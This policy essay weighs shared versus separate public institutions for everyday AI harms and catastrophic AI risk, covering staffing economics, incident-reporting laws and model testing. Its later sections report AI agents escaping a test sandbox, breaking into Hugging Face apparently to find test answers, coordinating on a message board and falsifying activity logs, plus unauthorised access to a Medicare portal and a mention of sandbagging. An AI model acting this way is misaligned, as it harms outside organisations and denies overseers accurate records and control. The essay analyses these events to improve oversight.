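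The last row implies, absurdly, that the merger would be worthwhile even if the specialists spent the whole year on complaints and did no catastrophe work. The model gives this result because it values an hour of their work at what it costs. A government that hires people to prevent mass deaths presumably thinks their work is worth more than their salaries. If it is worth three times its cost, the break-even point in the first row falls from 30% to 10%. The model also errs in the other direction, against the merger, by counting the diverted hours as wasted even though some complainants got a better answer.

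The sum fails when the government can't hire more specialists at any price, because it assumes that money can replace lost specialist time. If 10% of specialists' time is diverted, the merged office loses £2 million of their work, but it has saved £6 million and could hire replacements. But suppose that only 40 people in the country have the right biological knowledge and security clearance, and all of them already work in the merged office. The £6 million can't hire replacements, so the country loses the equivalent of four people's work. Training more would take years.

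In that situation a government should give more weight to specialists' hours than to the budget. This doesn't automatically favour separate offices, because specialists in a small office may have to write their own contracts and chase their own invoices. A merged office with an administrative team could give them back some of that time.

### One reserve or two

Offices also need spare staff for unusually busy periods, just as retailers need spare stock. One warehouse that serves two shops needs less spare stock than two separate warehouses, because one shop is often busy when the other is quiet. Eppen, an operations researcher, calculated the size of this saving in 1979.

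Suppose each office's workload varies around its average with a standard deviation of 10 staff. To cover a workload two standard deviations above average, each office keeps 20 spare people, so the two offices keep 40. If busy periods in one office are independent of those in the other, the standard deviation of the combined workload is √(10² + 10²), or about 14. A joint office can then cover the same two standard deviations with about 28 spare people, 29% fewer.

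Complaints and catastrophes are unlikely to have equal spreads, because complaints arrive fairly steadily, while a catastrophe team may go from needing nobody to needing hundreds of people. If the spreads are 1 and 10, separate offices need 2 and 20 spare people. The combined spread is √(10² + 1²), or about 10.05, so a joint office needs about 20 and saves only 9%. Nearly all of that saving comes from no longer keeping a separate reserve for complaints, while the reserve for catastrophes stays about the same size.

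The saving also shrinks if the busy periods tend to coincide. With equal spreads and a correlation of 0.5, it falls from 29% to 13%, and with fully correlated demands it disappears. Correlation is likely in an emergency. An AI-assisted pathogen would probably bring a wave of fake cures, cloned voices asking for donations and chatbots giving dangerous medical advice, all in the same weeks. Mutual aid between American states failed during COVID-19 because the states needed help at the same time.

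Eppen's result also assumes that demand follows a normal distribution, in which extreme weeks are very rare. *Inventory Pooling under Heavy-Tailed Demand*, by Bimpikis and Markakis, examines demand with more frequent extremes. It measures their likelihood with an exponent, α, which is lower when extremes are more likely. With n locations, separate reserves are n^((α−1)/α) times as large as a pooled one. For two locations, pooling saves 29% when α is 2, the value for a normal distribution, but 21% when α is 1.5 and 11% when α is 1.2. Other researchers estimated an α of 1.2 for book sales at Amazon. When α is below 1, pooling can increase the reserve needed.

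Nobody can estimate α for AI catastrophes, because there haven't been any. If they resembled wars and epidemics, in which a few events account for most of the deaths, Eppen's rule would overestimate the benefit of a joint reserve.

These models leave out the best reason to pool staff, which is that many complaints, including most about hiring, can wait. In an emergency, a joint office could immediately reassign most of its complaints staff to answer phones, keep records and contact companies. That would give it far more people than any reserve it could afford to keep idle. However, two separate offices could get the same help by agreeing in advance to lend each other staff, if the borrowed staff have trained for the work.

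### Why effort moves to the work that a manager can count

Specialists can drift away from catastrophe work without anyone deciding that they should. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied workers who have several tasks when their employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a school that pays teachers according to test scores. Critics of such schemes expect teachers to spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't measure. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina even gave her pupils answers to the state test to improve her own rating.

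In a simplified version of the model, an official divides her effort between complaints, t₁, and preventing catastrophes, t₂. The burden on her depends only on her total effort, so it is C(t₁ + t₂). Her manager can't measure prevention, so she gets a fixed salary plus a reward of a for each unit of complaints work. She chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximise a × t₁ − C(t₁ + t₂). If a is above zero, she spends no time on prevention, because both tasks are equally tiring but only complaints work earns a reward. If a is zero, she has no reason to prefer either task and will divide her time as her manager asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that when the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage and offer no reward for the measured task.

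An AI office can count the complaints it closes each month but not the catastrophes it prevents, because a year without a catastrophe looks the same whether the prevention team worked hard or did nothing. Few regulators pay staff per complaint, but closed cases can influence promotions, budgets and press coverage, which may have a similar effect. If a minister asks about the backlog every month, the director has a reason to move staff to complaints.

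The model's conclusion doesn't hold, or matters less, under several conditions:

- **Nothing depends on the count.** If staff have fixed salaries and ministers don't judge the director by the backlog, nobody gains by neglecting prevention. The price is that nobody has a special reason to clear the backlog either.
- **Staff care about the work.** Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without any reward, which is why a fixed wage can succeed. But in their model this goodwill doesn't protect prevention once complaints earn a reward, because the hours people would have given freely move too.
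- **One task makes the other easier.** An investigator who checks a model for bias may already have the access and records she needs to check its safeguards, so rewarding the bias work could bring more of both.
- **Different people do the two tasks.** A complaints team can then have targets without drawing anyone away from prevention.

To meet the third condition, supporters of bundling have to show that bias work saves staff effort on safeguards, not only that society needs both. In the formula for the best reward on the measured task, the numerator is B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂. B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the cost of extra effort on the unmeasured task rises as the worker does more of it. The best reward is lower if the tasks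 compete for effort (C₁₂ is positive) and higher if one makes the other easier (C₁₂ is negative). How the two tasks combine to benefit the public doesn't affect the reward in this way.

Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should make one person responsible for each task and group the tasks by how easy they are to measure. One employee takes the easily measured tasks, with stronger rewards and more work, while another takes the hard-to-measure ones, with weaker rewards and a lighter load. An AI agency could follow this advice with separate teams in one building, setting targets for the complaints team but not for the catastrophe team.

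They call this part of their model a first pass, and it assumes that the employer can divide the work into small tasks and group them freely. It covers two workers and their employer, but not a director who supervises both teams and has to explain the backlog herself. Such a director could still move people off the catastrophe team each time the backlog grows.

A law could stop her by forbidding the agency to use catastrophe specialists on complaints. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that employers often find it easier to ban an activity than to limit it, as when an office forbids personal phone calls. They show that even a valuable activity may be worth banning if it tends to take too much time. This suggests that the law could be sensible even though answering complaints is worthwhile, but the comparison is loose because the banned activities in their model benefit only the worker. The rule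 would keep d close to zero and preserve most of the saving on common functions. It would also prevent the specialists from helping when a software failure stops millions of benefit payments, unless the law made an exception.

The evidence for the theory comes mostly from business. American electronics firms, for example, were more likely to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent agents on commission, where managers found individual sales hard to measure. That fits the prediction that rewards should be weak when output is hard to measure, but we can infer little from it about how strongly a monthly backlog figure would affect a regulator.

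### How everyday work keeps an office in practice

Everyday cases take up staff time, but they can also keep an office able to act. Suppose 15% of an office's staff leave each year and it handles an emergency once a decade. By the next emergency, only about 20% of the people who handled the last one will still work there. An office with new cases every week doesn't lose its experience this way.

Quarantelli similarly worried that, without constant review, a good disaster plan could become "a paper shell without substance" as organisations come and go and officials change jobs. He thought writing the plan was a small part of planning, which also includes meetings, drills and informal contacts between organisations. Handling regular cases would keep many of those contacts up to date.

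Frequent practice can also teach the wrong habits. Fire crews learn to reach a burning building as fast as they can, but when a fire involves unidentified chemicals, they should often wait until they know what is burning. Quarantelli wrote that some fire departments turn minor chemical accidents into major disasters by applying their everyday standards. Similarly, investigators used to publishing their findings might reveal a dangerous weakness in a model before the company has fixed it.

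A separate catastrophe office could stay in practice through drills, but drills take time too. If its specialists needed to spend 10% of their time on drills to stay competent, and work on real complaints would keep them equally competent, a merged office could spend that 10% on complaints without losing any capacity for catastrophe work. The overhead model overstates the loss from diversion to the extent that everyday cases replace drills. Hiring complaints probably replace few drills, because they involve no urgency and little coordination.

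### Who would defend the budget

A separate catastrophe office might not survive long enough to be useful. Suppose it has a 50% chance of being closed within ten years because nothing visible has happened. A joint office, with thousands of complainants, has a 90% chance of surviving. If the joint office diverts 30% of its catastrophe specialists' time to everyday harms, the country can expect 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, of the planned catastrophe capacity in year ten, compared with 50% from the separate office. Diversion would have to exceed about 44% before the separate office did better. These probabilities are invented, but the collapse of interest in American civil defence shows that the risk of losing support is real.

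Quarantelli claimed that generic planning creates a stronger constituency, but he was writing about groups that all wanted better preparation for disasters. People who work on AI often disagree about which harms are realistic, so they are harder to bring together.

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) argues that people focused on current AI harms and people focused on catastrophic risk can cooperate despite their disagreements. It borrows from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same rule for different reasons and set aside the argument about reasons. The paper says such agreements made the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. In AI policy, one person might support limits on publishing risky research because criminals could use it now, and another because of what far more advanced systems could do later.

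Stix and Maas list four areas where this could work: norms for research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and protecting citizens from manipulation and control. Discrimination isn't on their list, although they note that scandals over discriminatory software had already changed policy, for example on British visa applications.

Stix and Maas support their case with three episodes from history. In one, scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete policy goals, kept in touch with officials and Soviet colleagues, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited such systems. In another, a public quarrel among nanotechnology researchers in 2003 reduced their field to a caricature, and Stix and Maas think the researchers lost a chance to influence policy as a result. Three chosen examples can't show that unity caused success,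 and Stix and Maas themselves say their proposal assumes that a united community has more influence than several small groups.

Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement between the two communities may break down as AI changes, because nobody has worked out its limits. It may also stop a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. The worst outcome is a vague principle, such as a promise of "responsible AI development", that hides the disagreement and commits nobody to anything. They also say that the two communities should not fully merge, so their argument supports a coalition but not necessarily a merged office.

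Survey evidence gives some reason to want a broad coalition. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three of 24 AI risks that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Random choices would have given each risk about 12.5%. A campaign about any one risk would therefore leave out the main concerns of most experts.

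The general public appears to care more about everyday harms than about catastrophic risks. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find which would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. The messages covered jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Participants repeatedly saw four random messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, those about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and those about existential risk did worst.

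This supports the idea that everyday harms bring in more people, but the detailed results don't fit the usual form of bundling well. Inequality, the theme closest to discrimination, was also among the least persuasive. A coalition built on these results would combine catastrophic risk with jobs and child safety, and would not obviously centre on a complaints office for hiring software.

The survey also has limits. Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to demand stronger regulation, and they wrote the messages themselves. They measured which message people preferred but not whether anyone went on to sign a petition. In their focus groups, people cared about losing their jobs to AI but seldom saw it as a political issue. They did the fieldwork in October 2025, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the ranking may have changed since.

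Their main political argument, which they did not test, is that concern about everyday harms will create demand for measures against AI risks in general. A parent who joins a campaign about chatbots and children may not care whether the new agency can detect a stolen model. If the agency later faces cuts, she will defend the part that protects children. This is a problem for the survival model, which treats survival and diversion as independent. The public that keeps a joint office open may also push it to spend more time on everyday cases, which would raise d.

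### Whether concern about catastrophe displaces concern about present harms

Critics of the attention given to existential risk have the opposite worry, that talk of extinction distracts people from discrimination, misinformation and other harms that are already happening. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. All three included Americans, and one also included people in the United Kingdom.

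Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes, how likely these outcomes were and how much they would matter.

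The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people in every group considered more likely than existential ones. The exception was the second experiment, where the rated impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people, it rose by 0.11 points, which was not statistically significant.

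This is good evidence that reading a few headlines about catastrophe doesn't make people stop caring about present harms. It doesn't show what years of such coverage would do. The respondents came from an online panel and did not have to divide a budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, says that the experiments don't settle how institutions set agendas and distribute funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It contrasts them with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

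One version of the distraction argument holds that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms by increasing hype and investment in AI. The philosophical paper *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment, since it could have caused both the investment and the worry about existential risk. The paper also questions whether more investment must take attention away from present harms, but accepts that technology executives could distract from them by resisting regulation and promoting self-regulation instead.

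For premise 4, the more important question is whether everyday harms displace work on catastrophes. Hoes and Gilardi's main finding was that respondents were consistently more worried about immediate harms. If voters and journalists feel the same, a joint office would face far more pressure over everyday complaints than over its catastrophe work. Respondents could worry more about one risk without worrying less about another, but a director who assigns an investigator to one case has to take her off something else. Records of how staff spent their time before and after an agency took on a second kind of AI harm would test premise 4 better than any opinion survey.

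## Reporting AI incidents through one channel or several

Governments have already had to choose between shared and separate institutions for one part of AI oversight, incident reporting. A parent may want to report that a chatbot encouraged her son to hurt himself, and an engineer may want to report that a model broke into another company's computers during testing. Lawmakers can give both the same reporting channel or send them to two offices that don't share files.

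### Five steps from report to response

Intake, the work of receiving reports, takes a form, a phone line, a secure way to send documents and someone to reply, and most of this can serve both the parent and the engineer. A single address also helps people who can't tell how serious their evidence is. In the loss-of-control scenario by Wasil and colleagues, worried employees at an AI company don't know whom to contact, or when anyone would take them seriously. Unlike the parent, the engineer also needs protection from her employer. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), gives some employees this protection if they report in good faith a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

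Triage means deciding which reports need attention first. Staff can usually rank everyday complaints by how badly someone has suffered and how many others have complained. An early sign of a catastrophe may not have hurt anybody, so staff have to recognise it from what the AI system did. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists the triage of incident information among the choices California faces in putting SB 53 into practice.

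Investigations into everyday AI harms and catastrophic risks start with the same requests for records and interviews, but then require different skills. An investigator needs statistics to show that hiring software marks down older applicants, but has to read thousands of an AI agent's actions in sequence to learn why it left its test environment.

The next step is sharing lessons, as NASA does when it sends out alerts based on pilots' reports. One office could send the alerts for all AI incidents, but it would need two rules about timing. It can publish a warning about biased software immediately, but it may have to hold a warning about a dangerous weakness in a model until the company has fixed it.

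The last step, emergency response, means acting within hours. Hiring complaints rarely require this, so emergency managers and cybersecurity teams have the most relevant experience. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that governments in a crisis usually rely on existing mechanisms. Its proposal, which is close to FEMA's layered plan, is to improve those channels in advance and then add what AI requires, including forensic skills, rapid-response teams and agreed conditions that trigger emergency powers.

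### What companies have to report, and to whom

The EU, California and New York have passed laws requiring AI incident reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has published a common format that any reporting scheme can adopt.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A "serious incident": death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure or a widespread breach | The national market surveillance authority | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
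| EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models | A serious incident | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" with a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety incident at a large frontier developer | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |
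| OECD common reporting framework | Any AI incident that a reporting scheme covers | None | Whichever body uses the format | Voluntary, published in February 2025 |

The EU's definition of a serious incident comes closest to covering everyday and catastrophic harms together. If hiring software breaks discrimination law, its provider has to notify the same kind of authority as the maker of a medical system that has killed a patient. The authority must then inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, and must tell the European Commission about every serious incident. The EU therefore collects these reports through a shared channel but divides the investigation among different bodies. Makers of the largest general-purpose models report to the AI Office instead, but since that office is part of the Commission, its staff should be able to see both sets of reports.

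The EU's combined channel has a weakness, because it relies on providers to recognise their own breaches. A hospital notices a death, but a company whose software rejects too many women may not know until somebody tests it. The channel could therefore receive many reports of physical accidents and few of discrimination.

SB 53 is much narrower. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury
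- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this results in death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour

An analysis by the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Only the fourth kind of incident can count before anyone is harmed. If pilots worked under similar rules, most near misses would go unreported.

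California has pooled frontier AI reporting with other emergencies but not with the offices that handle discrimination, which matters for the shared-capacity argument. Cal OES deals with earthquakes and wildfires, and its general cybersecurity centre runs the portal for SB 53. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the portal takes confidential reports from developers and the public, as well as summaries, normally every three months, of how developers assess the catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York has chosen a financial regulator that already receives notices of cyberattacks from banks within 72 hours, so its staff will at least be familiar with incident reporting.

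Outsiders cannot easily judge how well SB 53 works because the California Legislature exempted the reports from the state's public-records law, and Cal OES must consider trade secrets and security before passing any on. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, a state legislator asked whether the portal had received anything. Jonathan Snow, who runs homeland security at Cal OES, gave no number and turned to the state's talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). The first annual report on incidents reviewed by Cal OES is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

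The OECD format has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, and covers both everyday and catastrophic incidents. The OECD also defines an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so, which includes near misses. A government that adopted this category would receive more early signs of danger but also far more false alarms, and its staff would have to tell them apart.

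### How many false alarms an early sign is worth

Suppose one office receives 10,000 reports a year about every kind of AI harm, and 10 of them are early signs of something grave. Its screening process catches 90% of the early signs and wrongly flags 5% of the other reports. It would flag 9 of the 10 signs along with about 500 other reports, so fewer than one in 50 flagged reports would be an early sign.

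Suppose a separate channel takes only frontier AI incidents. It receives 200 reports, 6 of them early signs. The same screen catches about 5 of the 6 and raises about 10 false alarms, so roughly one flagged report in three is an early sign. The other four early signs never reach this channel because the people who saw them mistook them for a faulty product or ordinary fraud.

Which channel is better depends on how much harm a missed sign would lead to. The wide channel finds 3.6 more early signs and produces 490 more false alarms, or about 136 for each extra sign. If each false alarm takes a specialist two days and costs $1,000, an extra sign costs $136,000. Perhaps only one early sign in 1,000 would have led to a catastrophe that the office could prevent. Each catastrophe prevented would then cost $136 million, well below the $1 billion in damage at which SB 53's definition begins. If the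 figure were one in 10,000, the cost would be $1.36 billion, and the case for the wide channel would depend on the lives saved rather than the property damage avoided.

False alarms also use up specialists' time. Five hundred of them at two days each would occupy between four and five specialists all year, which is more than a tenth of the country's specialists if it has only 40. Staff who review hundreds of false alarms also start to expect the next report to be one. If they dismiss four in ten of the real signs that the screen passes to them, the wide channel ends up with 5.4 signs, the same number that the narrow channel's screen finds.

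A second screen changes the result more than the choice of channel does:

| Arrangement | Early signs found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One wide channel, one screen | 9.0 | 500 |
| One narrow channel, one screen | 5.4 | 10 |
| One wide channel, two screens | 8.1 | 25 |

In the last row, generalists screen all 10,000 reports and pass on the 509 they flag. Specialists then briefly screen each of these with the same accuracy. They keep 8 of the 10 signs and have 25 false alarms left to investigate in full. The calculation assumes that the two screens make unrelated mistakes. In practice, a harmless report that looks alarming to a generalist may also look alarming to a specialist, so the real number of false alarms would be higher. Even so, the calculation suggests that a government can share intake and keep specialists for triage, as long as the generalists know what to pass on.

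As in aviation, missing one report matters less when the same fault keeps producing more. If the screen has a one in ten chance of missing each report, and three people independently report the same dangerous chatbot, the chance that it misses all three is one in 1,000. A model used only by a company's own staff may produce a single report, so the chance of missing it remains one in ten. The case for accepting many false alarms is therefore strongest for reports from inside AI companies, although these are the fewest.

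Companies also have to search their own records, where early signs can be much rarer. At the August hearing, Kyla Guru of Anthropic said her company had gone through 141,000 test logs after the Hugging Face breach and found three cases in which models had got into real organisations' systems. A screen that wrongly flagged 5% of those logs would have produced about 7,000 false alarms. A search like this needs a criterion, such as whether a model contacted any computer outside the test, that is more exact than a reader's judgement.

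Ordinary cybersecurity offers some encouragement. Thomas McClellan of the security company Palo Alto Networks told the same hearing that its operations centre, with 12 or 14 staff, reduces about 90 billion events a day to a few cases that need a person. He has a commercial interest in the claim, but the approach is plausible because attackers reuse their methods and the company has many past attacks to learn from. Nobody has a comparable collection of early signs of an AI catastrophe, so software trained on past complaints would probably learn to find similar complaints rather than those signs.

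### The breach at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when a large group of its agents got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to the test. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. The agents were active inside its systems for about two and a half days. The only customer content they reached was five datasets apparently linked to hacking tests.

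Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, stopped it, and told the public on 16 July. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests only some days after Hugging Face had shut it down. So ordinary security staff, guarding against intruders of any kind, detected the best-known loss-of-control incident so far. That supports the shared-capacity argument, because they didn't need a theory of AI catastrophe to detect the intrusion.

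But Hugging Face's staff could not have discovered by themselves why it happened, because OpenAI had the records of the test and it took specialists to interpret them. OpenAI gave access to METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study the risks of advanced AI. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR found that around 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board, that 700 had joined the attack, and that parts of the agents' activity logs were false. The distinct-capacity view is right about this step, because an investigator who was used to trusting a company's records would have reached the wrong conclusions.

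The investigators also had no legal power to demand documents, so despite their expertise they depended on OpenAI's permission. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated. An ordinary regulator with that power could have asked about May, even if it then had to hire METR to explain the answers.

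Snow told the August hearing that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold and that everything the state knew came from voluntary disclosure. His office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". KQED and Mission Local both explain that the law leaves out incidents during evaluations. But the exclusion covers evaluations designed to bring out deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion arguably does not apply. If the agents falsified logs to get round the company's monitoring, a lawyer could argue that the only condition still in doubt was whether this materially increased catastrophic risk. Nobody could have answered that question quickly without the specialists.

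A wider reporting trigger would have helped only if it had covered the early signs. The attack on Hugging Face lasted less than a week, so a report within 15 days of discovery would have reached the state after it ended. If the trigger had covered the irregular activity in May, Cal OES would have had a report by 15 June, even if OpenAI had found the activity on the last day of the month and used all 15 days. That is more than three weeks before the first action that Hugging Face reconstructed.

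Cal OES might still have done nothing with a report. Its staff were still writing procedures for such reports in August, seven months after SB 53 took effect. SB 53 also does not require companies to maintain a means of shutting a model down, as an earlier California bill would have. On the day of the hearing, the California Governor's Office (2026) announced a programme to help Cal OES and its partners detect AI-enabled cyber threats sooner and respond faster. The programme builds on a general emergency body, as all-hazards planners recommend, but it is aimed at protecting services such as water. In this incident, the danger came from a test that the state did not know about.

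OpenAI has since asked for a broader law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants SB 53 to require monitoring for serious incidents during training and evaluation, meaning conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would have covered the Hugging Face incident and much else, since California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If three companies reported on that scale, Cal OES would receive about 240 reports, close to the 200 in the narrow channel above. A small specialist team could read them all without screening them first.

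### What ordinary law enforcement added

The special reporting law did not address the incident, but officials who normally deal with fraud and unfair business practices acted. In August, 15 states demanded information from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced its part in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which it filed under fraud protection and consumer alerts. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued on 16 November. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, claims that rest on laws not specific to AI.

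The best evidence so far that powers meant for everyday harms are useful for frontier incidents comes from California's complaint against OpenAI. It alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents by the time of the lawsuit but had told investigators of more than 80. If that is right, consumer-protection lawyers learned of about three times as many incidents as the public did, though the figure does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. OpenAI replied that it has worked constructively with the attorney general, and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has found. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reports that Attorney General Bonta said the company failed to give detailed information about dozens of other incidents.

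The attorney general also acted too slowly to help in an emergency. He sued four months after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, which is quick for a lawsuit. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he can seek $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, or $400,000 in total if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation. A court order forcing the company to change how it tests models would matter far more, but a judge would have to write it, probably with help from the same few specialists.

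Another episode in the complaint shows how little time there can be for a response. On 20 September, according to the state, an agent left its test environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until staff intervened. Even with SB 53's 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent threats, a government office, whether merged or separate, might not hear about such an incident until it was over. The company therefore has to be able to stop its own systems, and the government's useful role is to check beforehand that it can.

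### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI's systems gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The warning came from OpenAI, which had the records of what its systems had done and reported the access to the Australian government in September. Patients would have had little reason to complain, because looking at a portal does not delay a refund or cancel an appointment.

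The delay has two possible explanations, and they call for different remedies. If OpenAI knew about the access in June, any of the legal deadlines in the table would have brought the report forward by weeks. If it learned of the access only when it later searched its records, as Anthropic did with its three cases, a deadline that starts at discovery would have changed nothing, and the remedy is to make companies search sooner. Such a deadline can also reward companies for not searching.

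The case also falls into both of the categories that the distinct-capacity view separates. For patients, it is a privacy matter, which Australia's privacy regulator handles every week when organisations report data breaches. For people who worry about losing control of AI, it matters that a system went somewhere it was not supposed to go, whatever it saw there. The people who run the portal would know which records were within reach, privacy officials would know what to tell patients, and an AI specialist would have to work out from OpenAI's logs whether the system had made a mistake or knowingly bypassed a limit. No single office is likely to employ all three, so the same report has to reach each of them, which requires a rule about forwarding reports more than a merger of institutions.

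Forwarding is hardest between countries. SB 53 lets Cal OES pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it does not list foreign governments. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare access to California in June, Australia's government would still have depended on officials in Washington to pass it on. Chatham House suggests that allied countries could place rapid-response teams in the international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. It also suggests that the UN's digital office could write protocols for cross-border incidents. Both would take time to set up, but California could add foreign governments to its list with a short amendment. If California and Australia both used the OECD's format, Australian officials could read the report without asking what the fields meant.

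## Testing models for bias and for dangerous capabilities

Testing can reveal a fault earlier than incident reports, which come only after somebody has noticed it. People who test for bias and people who test for dangerous capabilities both give a model inputs and score its outputs, so testing looks like the easiest function to share. But they want to know different things, which affects how many tests they need, whom they employ and how much they can conclude from a clean result.

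### Average behaviour and best performance

A bias test estimates how a system treats ordinary people on average. Suppose a labour regulator wants to know whether hiring software marks down older applicants. The tester runs a large set of realistic CVs through the software, set up exactly as the employer uses it, and compares the approval rates of older and younger applicants. A single rejection is almost no evidence of bias, since that applicant may have lacked a qualification. The tester has no reason to trick the software with strange inputs, because she wants to know how it treats the people who actually apply.

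A dangerous-capability test looks for the most a model can do when skilled people try to draw it out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models, does this in two stages for cyberattacks (*Our Research Agenda*, May 2025). Staff first run more than 80 automated tests, the hardest of which need roughly the skills of a cybersecurity expert. These tests are quick but often underestimate what a model can do, so teams of cyber and AI specialists also work with the model directly, for instance to find out how little human help an AI agent needs to complete a task.

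*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that when a model completes a task in a capability test, testers know for certain that it can do at least that much. A failure is weaker evidence, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way or stopped too early. AISI reported in 2026 that raising an agent's computing limit changed its measured capability. It has also tested ten methods for detecting "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. A bias tester can usually resolve an unclear result by testing more CVs, but a capability tester who keeps repeating the same 1,000 prompts may still miss the one that works.

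The two methods don't correspond exactly to everyday and catastrophic harm. A tester could try to provoke a chatbot into racist abuse, which is a search for the worst case. AISI, meanwhile, has measured how often models comply with ordinary requests for help with crime. Its staff wrote questions on subjects such as embezzlement, reworded them many times, and had another AI model grade each answer as a refusal, an unsubstantial answer or a substantial one. The result is a rate, much like an approval rate in a bias test. AISI acknowledged that this rate shows only what a model does when someone asks once, in text, and not what a persistent criminal could get.

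### How many cases each test needs

Suppose hiring software approves 50% of younger applicants and 45% of older ones. The number of cases a tester needs in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, which means that if the software treated both groups alike, the tester would wrongly report a gap one time in 20. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means that she would detect a real gap of this size four times in five. With these rates, n is 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 per group. Halving the gap to 2.5 points raises the number to about 6,300, and a gap of one point takes about 39,200.

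A tester who can run the software herself needs far fewer CVs. She can submit each one twice, changing only the details that reveal the applicant's age. Suppose the software approves only the younger version of 6% of the CVs and only the older version of 1%. The gap is still five points, but she can detect it with about 220 CVs, because each applicant is compared with himself and differences in qualifications cancel out. An investigator who has only the employer's past records can't do this.

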